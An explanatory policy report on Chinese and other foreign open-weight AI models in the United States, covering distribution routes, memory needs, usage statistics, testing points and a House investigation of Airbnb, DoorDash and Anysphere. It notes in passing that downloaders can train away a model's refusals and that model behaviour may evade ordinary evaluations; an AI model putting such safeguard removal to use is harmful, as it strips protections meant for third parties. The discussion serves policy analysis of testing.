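# Foreign open-weight AI models on US platforms and the difficulty of testing them first

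## Open-weight models, their foreign developers and the points at which they can be tested

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. These numbers hold what the model has learned about language, facts and reasoning. Anyone with the file and computers with enough memory to load it can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a few partners, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly for anyone to download, usually on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models run by a New York company of the same name. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, and American companies build products on them. US government testers can often examine a new American model before its launch, but they usually get access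 to a Chinese one at about the same time as the public. How much that matters, and whether a law could change it, depends on how these models spread and what a test can establish once the weights are public.

Companies and newspapers often loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software comes with code that people can read and change, but many open-weight models are released without their training data. Gu Yekai explained in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. Licences also vary. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found, in a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China, that some newer licences require large commercial users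 to negotiate a separate agreement.

Starting such a model takes little skill. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for its V4.1-Flash model gives one command that installs a free program for serving models and a second that loads the model and starts it. Getting the hardware is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. 问舟 (2026) gave these figures in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* and concluded that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running the model. A company can run it on a rented cluster.

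### Why nobody can take a release back

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse certain requests, and can also add filters, identity checks and logs, and close accounts. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, whereas Moonshot cannot restrict how people use Kimi K3.1 Pro. When someone downloads a model, the only one of these protections that comes with it is the trained refusals, which that person can remove with further training.

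A developer can replace an open-weight model on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded. DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out its V4-Pro model and that, from 14 September 2026, it would send every request for V4-Pro on its service to the newer V4.1-Flash. The downloaded copies of V4-Pro still run. If V4-Pro had contained a dangerous flaw, DeepSeek could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but weights have no built-in update channel, and the developer has no list of who holds them.

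The House Committee on Homeland Security compared the models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. Unlike that equipment, which stays where it was installed, a model can pass into other products after a buyer has adapted and renamed it, and those products need not disclose where it came from. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that once a developer releases a model, others can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

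If a government persuaded the large American cloud companies to drop an open-weight model, much of the model's ordinary commercial use would end. But criminal groups, foreign agencies and careful hobbyists with their own copies could still run it, and those are the users that worry people most.

### Who publishes the models

When the two House committees opened their investigation, their chairmen named four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). A fuller list follows.

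- DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, in September 2026 and a revised version, V4.1-Flash-1017, in October. It has promised a larger V4.1-Pro.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family. Its flagship since November is Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba is keeping this one closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. Its recent open models include Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which it scheduled for release in August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026).
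- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. It put the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November 2026.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models; GLM-5.3 is the version in the benchmark table that 问舟 printed in November. The company is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which it restricts exports of US technology.
- MiniMax, of Shanghai, has published several language models. In July 2026 it launched H3, which generates video with sound, as Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reported.
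- StepFun, also of Shanghai, publishes models in its Step series.
- Xiaomi, better known for telephones and cars, makes MiMo. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open model on one widely used ranking on 20 October 2026, according to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it within the week.
- Mistral, of Paris, is the main developer here that is foreign and not Chinese. It has published weights since its first model in 2023, though it keeps some models closed.

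Companies decide model by model whether to release weights, as Qwen4-Max illustrates. American companies release open models too. Brand and Lambert also listed new ones from Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. They called Reflection's Beam the strongest American model under a permissive licence, but did not consider it the smartest open model available.

### What open weights are good for

Privacy is one reason businesses want these models. A company that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send its customers' messages to the developer. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the House committees, which are critical of Chinese AI, accepted that such hosting substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

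Price is another factor. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of new input to V4.1-Flash and $0.60 per million tokens of output (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts...*). Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, half the rates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). These are the developers' own prices. Because the weights are public, other companies can sell the same models for less.

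It is debatable how much of the models' low price comes from their openness. The House Committee on Homeland Security attributed the low prices partly to state investment and subsidised computing, which let the leading Chinese developers carry heavy losses. Brand and Lambert, however, cited estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin is up to 90%. Both can be true, because the gross margin on answering questions excludes the cost of training the model.

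Users can also change an open-weight model, usually by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers in Singapore built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, from Alibaba's Qwen. Few organisations there could have paid to train such a model from scratch.

Researchers can inspect open weights and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, which a closed service rarely allows. On DeepSeek's service, for example, the name "V4-Pro" referred to different models before and after 14 September. UK AISI, whose job includes addressing misuse, counts private hosting, tailoring, open collaboration and several kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. A rule that stopped publication altogether would eliminate all these benefits, so proposals to test the models have to take them into account.

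### What a test measures, and who runs it

The two relevant kinds of test are capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures whether it can write a complete working attack. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. Better tools, more attempts and more computing time can raise a score. A safeguard evaluation measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists attempts to trick it.

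A strong capability in a closed model may be tolerable if the safeguards are also strong, because every user has to go through them. For an open-weight model, a safeguard evaluation applies to the version the developer published, and the first person to retrain the model can make the result obsolete. A capability evaluation is more likely to hold for later copies, though further training can add skills and make it outdated too.

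The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. UK AISI does similar work in Britain, and the two sometimes test a model together. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified government networks, set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help defend American AI systems and study threats to them. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that the House committees drew on.

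### Four points at which someone could require a test

The earliest opportunity to test a model comes before the developer publishes it. An American developer launching a closed model can give CAISI access while the model is still private, as several companies do under voluntary arrangements. If the results are bad, the company can still add filters, limit access to a few trusted customers or delay the release. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview from general release because of the danger.

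Only the developer of a foreign open-weight model controls who can test it before the weights are published. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. No US body could check that before the release without Moonshot's permission, and UK AISI later found that the published model was still a capable hacker. There is no equivalent of a limited launch after the upload. Moonshot let developers everywhere download, run and adapt the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 from the day it released them, 27 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

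Some developers leave a gap between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for over a week before it published the weights, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the weights did. For K3.1 Pro, the gap was about twelve days. But developers do not have to leave a gap, and DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on its service and on Hugging Face at almost the same time. Even when there is a gap, an assessment can only warn people, because the testers have no power to delay the release of the weights.

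China's government could have that power. Its Ministry of Commerce has proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier AI models abroad. However, Brand and Lambert noted that approval would be automatic for open-source technology, and they thought the reaction to the proposal was overblown. France and the European Union are the governments with direct authority over Mistral.

The next opportunity to test a model is before a US host lists it. A host runs models on its own servers, sells access to them and chooses which ones to offer. American law can easily be enforced against it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department set out good practice for security testing by cloud companies that offer models from developers they have no reason to trust. Testing by hosts ought to work best for the largest models,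 because few customers own machines that can hold 1.4 terabytes of weights, so most will rent. It does much less for a small model that fits on a laptop. It also wouldn't stop people from downloading the weights. Even if Hugging Face, an American company, refused a file, the developer could post it on a Chinese platform such as AtomGit.

A buyer can test a model before deploying it, and it controls how that testing is done. It knows things a government laboratory does not, such as which customer records the model will have access to and which actions it may take. It can also test the exact version it means to use, after its own fine-tuning. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, according to IANS. It has a practical reason to test early, since it estimated that replacing one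 model embedded in a larger system would take six months. But a buyer that wants to know whether a model mishandles delivery orders has little reason to look for dangers to other people, such as a stranger using the same weights to attack a bank.

After release, anyone with the hardware can also test a model repeatedly and without permission, whether that is CAISI, UK AISI, a university or a rival company. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of the release of an advanced Chinese system. In practice, evaluations have taken longer. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, late enough for NIST to report download counts from a month after release. UK AISI published K3.1 Pro's results on its new simulated networks about five weeks after the weights were released.

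Open-weight models need repeated testing because new versions keep appearing. DeepSeek replaced its September model with a revised one in about five weeks, and other people release modified versions of each model. Testers can get some advance notice from closed models they have already examined. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, so testers who find a worrying capability in a closed model can estimate roughly when a model with a similar capability will be free to download. A worrying result on an open model can persuade a host to drop it or a buyer to switch, but people who have already downloaded the model can ignore the result.

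## How the models reach US clouds and devices, and what usage records show

Chinese developers usually release a new open-weight model as a set of files on Hugging Face. Within days, Americans may be using it through a cloud company's catalogue, a smaller host, a router (a service that passes each request to one of many hosts), another company's product or a copy on a laptop. These routes differ in who decides to offer the model and who receives the prompts (the text that users type or upload).

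| Route | Who decides to offer the model | Who receives the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or paid service | The developer | The developer, often in China |
| Large cloud catalogue (Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure catalogue, Google's Vertex AI) | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Smaller host (Together AI, Fireworks) | The host | The host |
| Router (OpenRouter, Vercel's AI Gateway) | The router and its hosts | The router, then whichever host answers |
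| Product built on a derivative model | The product's maker | The maker and any host it uses |
| User's own computer or phone | The user | Nobody else |

### From the upload to the cloud catalogue

Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face without waiting for approval. The company scans uploaded files for malware and for code that could run on the computer of someone who loads them. These scans don't test what the model can do, such as how well it writes malware.

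The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can host a model once its weights are public. Their customers pay by the token and never handle the weights. Under a permissive licence, the host needs no agreement with the developer.

US cloud platforms can list a foreign model within days of its release. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Microsoft added it to its Azure catalogue on 29 January, and Amazon offered it the next day. Microsoft therefore had at most nine days to test the model. It said it had red-teamed R1 (attacked it on purpose to find its failures), run automated assessments of its behaviour and reviewed its security, but the announcement gave no scores. Microsoft also switched on a content filter by default and let customers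 opt out. A hosted copy can therefore have a protection that the downloaded weights lack, although the host decides how strict it is.

Customers can still run a model on a cloud after the provider removes it from its catalogue. Amazon lets Bedrock customers import their own weights for many common model designs, and all the large clouds rent out processors on which customers can load any model that fits. In those cases, the cloud company may not know which model is running. A request to "drop" a model would have to cover these arrangements too, and they are much harder to police than a public list.

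Routers add another step. A customer of OpenRouter, the best-known router, writes its software once and can then call hundreds of models. Several hosts often compete to serve the same model, and one of them may be its developer. Unless the customer has restricted the choice, one request to a DeepSeek model could go to an American data centre and the next to China. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 131 hosts on the platform, up from 78 a year earlier, and about 1.8 new models a day in 2026, or roughly 650 a year. Government laboratories that spend weeks on a single model could not test them all, and most would not be worth testing.

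Customers also adopt new models quickly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's records by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that new open models often reached production-scale use within weeks of release. The increases in use lasted beyond the first weeks, which suggests that companies were doing more than trying the models out. A warning that takes five weeks, as UK AISI's network results for Kimi K3.1 Pro did, would reach many companies after they had built the model into a product or internal system.

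### The developer's app and the American copy

Arguments about Chinese AI often conflate DeepSeek's app with its weights. CyberScoop reports that the House Select Committee on China, in its report on DeepSeek, concluded that the website and app gave China a direct channel for collecting Americans' private data. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* adds that the committee found the data passed through infrastructure connected to a firm the US government has designated a Chinese military company.

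That finding does not apply to a copy of the same model on an American host's servers, because the developer receives no data unless the host sends it. For example, Amazon tells Bedrock customers that it does not share their prompts with the models' developers. Banning the app therefore does little to restrict the weights. Whatever the developer trained into the weights also remains when they are hosted in a US data centre.

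### Derivative models

Many people encounter Chinese models under other names. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, more than Meta's and Google's combined. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) found that 63% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

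These counts depend largely on uploaders reporting which model they started from. They include many experiments that hardly anyone uses and omit derivatives that companies keep private, such as Airbnb's customised Qwen models. The number of published derivatives shows reasonably well which models developers like to build on, but it is a poor measure of how many Americans use the results.

OpenRouter's records show how a model's origin can be obscured. Between November 2024 and November 2025, models from TNG, a German consultancy, handled 1.13 trillion tokens on the platform, more than Moonshot's 0.92 trillion. TNG's best-known models, the Chimera series, combine weights from several DeepSeek models. Aubakirova and colleagues sorted models by where their developers worked. Applied strictly, that rule would put Chimera outside China. A buyer who screened suppliers by nationality could also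 miss Chimera's Chinese origin.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model can run outside a data centre depends mostly on how much memory its weights fill. The sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 or 8 bits each, and quantising them to 4 bits is popular because it saves a lot of memory for a modest loss of quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as the earlier Kimi K3 described in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). At 4 bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.4 trillion bytes.

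| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | Data-centre machines |
| 552 billion (DeepSeek V4.1-Flash) | 1.1 TB | 552 GB | 276 GB | One server, or a very expensive desktop |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | One high-end gaming card |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | A laptop or a high-end phone |

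Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The 4-bit version of K3.1 Pro would barely fit on ten of them, two more than a standard server has. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, so an individual could hold a 4-bit copy of V4.1-Flash on a single machine. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but this saves computing time rather than memory, because the next token may need different weights.

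The formula gives a minimum, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the text's length. In October 2026 the average request from an automated agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for ordinary human use. A phone that has enough memory for a short chat with an 8-billion-parameter model might run out on an agent's task.

Smaller models are also less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best scores available on different hardware, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The best model for a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. The top closed and open models were only three points apart, so moving from a data centre to one graphics processor lowers the score far more than moving from a closed model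 to an open one.

Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio download a compressed model and run it with a few clicks. The compressed file often comes from a volunteer rather than the original developer. No host checks the file or filters what the model writes. After the download, the model can run offline, and no usage statistics include that use.

### What the adoption figures count

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to Hugging Face data cited in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The Stanford researchers counted Hugging Face downloads from August 2024 to August 2025 and found lower shares for both countries, 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States.

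The most likely explanation for the jump from 17% to 41% in China's share is that the two counts assigned models to countries differently. The American share also more than doubled, and the two countries together account for about a third of downloads in the Stanford count but over three quarters in the later one, even though the periods overlap by half a year. Both counts put China slightly ahead. Hugging Face (2026), however, found that popular American organisations had consistently published more repositories than a similar number of Chinese organisations, though the Chinese total was climbing steeply.

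Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts a new machine, and one download by a company can serve millions of customers. UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, citing Mozilla's first edition, gives Qwen 942 million downloads by February 2026, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama, but these are certainly not counts of users.

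Routers record actual use. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on the platform were Chinese, and their models handled 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November.

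Agents inflate the token totals because they send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, and the same text is counted each time. In November, agents' accounts sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made only 21% of its requests. Repeated text does not fully explain the Chinese lead, however, since Mozilla found that DeepSeek also overtook Google in the number of requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Closed models still lead in spending, with nearly three quarters of the platform's total.

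OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models, so they are more likely than most to try a cheap new one. The growth also appears on the AI Gateway of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens there rose from about 11% in April 2026 to 62% on 22 August, but warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Vercel's figure covers open-weight models from every country.

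Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, surveyed about 1,400 developers with the research firm SlashData and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. However, the report includes findings that weaken the case for open models, such as that they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The 79% also includes users of American and European open models, and only 277 of the weighted respondents were in North America.

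American Action Forum cites a similar figure for Chinese models in particular, from a report that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use them. The figure covers only developers who had already chosen open tools, so it doesn't show what share of all developers or companies uses a Chinese model.

The most relevant survey of American companies comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models had 19% of usage, up from 11% a year before, but only 4% of spending. According to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI* (2026), the firm surveyed nearly 400 executives responsible for over $4 billion of AI spending, and 89% of their spending on open models went to Chinese ones, including 61% to Kimi. Together, these figures imply that Chinese open models receive about 3.6% of US companies' spending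 on models.

Very little of that money has to reach China, because a company that runs Qwen on rented processors pays only its cloud provider. IANS reported that Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees they had paid no Chinese model developer and had no commercial agreement with one, and that the committees concluded spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology.

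Payment records have the same gap. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counted customers that paid a model-serving platform as its best available proxy for the use of open and Chinese models. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 5.8% of businesses that spent anything on AI paid such a platform in June, up from 4.5% in January. The figure reached 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The measure includes companies that use these platforms only for American models, and it would miss a company that used Qwen through Amazon and paid for it on its ordinary Amazon bill.

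Ramp also found that 96.4% of businesses paying a model-serving platform paid OpenAI or Anthropic as well. The median customer of these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that spends on AI. These are heavy users adding cheap models for some of their work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) likewise describes companies using cheaper models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and reserving expensive ones for their hardest problems.

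No published figure measures what share of American AI use runs on Chinese weights. The share almost certainly rose quickly in 2026, because gateway data, surveys and payment records all show an increase, and their flaws are quite different. Its level is much less certain, with available figures ranging from a few per cent of corporate spending to half the tokens on a marketplace for developers. This uncertainty matters less for testing policy than it might seem, because even the low figure includes heavy users who build products for other people.

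### Where "from 1% to 30%" comes from

The statistic that American policy articles quote most often comes from a much narrower source than its wording suggests. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports that Chinese models rose from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* gives nearly the same numbers for "total global use" and attributes them to the OpenRouter study by Aubakirova and colleagues.

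In the study, Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging 13% over the whole year. The popular version overstates this by comparing one of the lowest weeks with the highest ones and presenting the result as a steady level. It also treats tokens on one platform as the world's "workloads".

It is hard to say how small OpenRouter's share of global use was. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology podcast, puts it at 1–2% of token volume. That is a weak source, but no better estimate seems to be available. The figure also doesn't measure US use, since more than half of OpenRouter's use came from accounts with billing addresses abroad.

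Website traffic gives nearly the opposite impression for the same year. RAND (2026) counted visits to the websites of large chatbots and found that American models received about 93% of them in August 2025. Those counts include people who open ChatGPT in a browser but miss software that calls a model directly, which is mostly what OpenRouter records. The two figures can therefore both be right, and neither measures the share of all AI use worldwide.

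Chinese models had 55% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 2 November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, and the platform had grown from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to around 200 trillion in less than a year. Earlier figures for the Chinese share are out of date.

### Price and licence terms

Hosts of the same open-weight model sell nearly the same product, so they compete on price, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer of a closed model doesn't face this competition. On OpenRouter in November, open-weight models accounted for 73% to 78% of tokens but only a little over a quarter of spending, so a token from a closed model cost, on average, roughly eight to ten times as much as one from an open-weight model.

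The price gap is much smaller between the best models. According to Mozilla, September's best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and 30% as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored two points higher. Much of the open models' advantage on routers comes from customers choosing smaller, cheaper models that are good enough for the job.

Open weights were only one reason AI became cheaper. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between early January and late November 2026. 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenRouter attributed 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of stored input, for which hosts charge much less.

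On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla called the first such rise by an open developer. Customers who objected could switch to other hosts offering the same weights at their own prices, an option they would not have had with a closed model.

The licence determines whether they can do so in future. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Some newer licences go further and require certain large users to negotiate. The House Homeland Security Committee took these as a sign that Chinese developers had begun to make money from the popularity of their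 models.

Earlier licences set similar thresholds. Since 2023 the US company Meta has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a licence to its Llama models, and in 2024 Alibaba set a threshold of 100 million for its largest Qwen2.5 model. Such terms affect companies that are large and visible enough to be sued. They also give those companies a contract in which they could ask for the developer's test results, which a download under the MIT licence did not offer.

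Stricter terms on a new model do not apply to older models released under the MIT licence. Users put off by the new price or licence can keep using the old version, which still has any flaws that testers have since found in it.

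## Case reports: companies that adopted the models and attackers who used them

Usage records count tokens and downloads, but they rarely show who used a model or what for. In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation to find out by asking companies. On 20 November their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, with a separate classified annex.

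### How the committees investigated

On 29 April, the chairmen wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They wrote to DoorDash in late July. The DoorDash letter contained requests in seven categories, according to HaystackID, a firm that manages documents for lawsuits and investigations. The chairmen asked for a list of every Chinese model with its version and any changes, and for DoorDash's own benchmark results and security tests. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The House Homeland Security Committee also drew on classified briefings, closed-door roundtables, and conversations with cybersecurity executives and American developers of frontier models.

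Outsiders can't check what people told the committees in private, and American developers have a financial stake because they lose business to cheap open models. The companies' descriptions of how they use the models are better evidence, since the companies had little reason to exaggerate that use to critical lawmakers.

The three companies' use of Chinese models had come to light before the committees investigated. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the previous October that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). An independent developer had already found a Chinese model inside Anysphere's product. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that the DoorDash letter cited a public post by co-founder Andy Fang. The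 committees called the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

### The five findings

The report has five main findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track because a download requires no contract with the developer.
2. Companies choose the models for their cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes at the same price and quality.
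3. Much of the models' apparent progress comes from American models, through distillation, and American firms sell Chinese developers training data.
4. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, and the developers have begun to make money from that dependence.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and their behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

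The first finding fits the usage records. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of the tokens American users requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. For the second finding, the committees cited an independent ranking that placed the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The fourth finding is partly about motive, which is harder to establish. The committees cited an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quoted researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with ties that are hard to break. These sources show what officials want and how some Chinese researchers understand the policy, but not that Alibaba or Moonshot published weights to advance it. Alibaba's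 decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed also fits poorly with a single national plan.

The committees also looked at Chinese military purchasing. IANS reported that a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and that for another project the military wanted models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees noted that large American companies use some of the same model families. This overlap is weak evidence about the safety of the American copies, because any army can download public weights.

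### Anysphere

Anysphere released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code inside Cursor, in March 2026. The company said the model performed about as well as the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The launch announcement did not mention that Anysphere had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

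Anysphere confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi after an independent developer identified the base model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said the company should have named Kimi from the start. A colleague said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model went into the base, and the rest went into Anysphere's own training. Testing Kimi would therefore have covered only part of the training that shaped Composer 2's behavior.

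Anysphere's published tests of Composer 2 measured how well it programmed. Anysphere sold the model under its own brand, so a customer whose employer forbade Chinese models could have broken that rule without knowing it.

### Airbnb

Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said the company chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

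In their April letter, the chairmen expressed concern about Airbnb's customer data and the integrity of its systems, according to the House Select Committee on China. Airbnb's use of American servers mostly addresses the concern about data. The concern about integrity remains, because a model that summarises a complaint can influence how a human agent resolves it, wherever the server is. Chesky had publicly named Qwen, but a guest using the assistant might not have heard about it.

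### DoorDash

DoorDash uses many more models. It told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a low threshold for a company its size, so the 25 may include several modest projects. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Inventory fits DoorDash best because it delivers from shops as well as restaurants.

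DoorDash tested a configuration of Kimi K2.6 on DashBench, its internal benchmark. The committees asked how that configuration compared with American models and what security and reliability testing DoorDash had done. A company benchmark mainly shows whether a cheaper model does the company's work well enough, which usually decides the purchase.

None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment, so their side comes mainly from the committees' summary. In the first 20 or so pages of the report, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of them had broken a law. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the DoorDash inquiry politically driven and warned that such pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The committees' second finding supports the warning about costs.

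### How far the Huawei comparison holds

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later took years and public money. The chairmen described a similar pattern with DJI's Chinese-made drones and argued that AI models are now spreading the same way.

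The economic part of the comparison is convincing. Airbnb chose Qwen for much the same reasons a rural carrier would choose Huawei, and in both cases the buyer saves money while others bear some of the risk.

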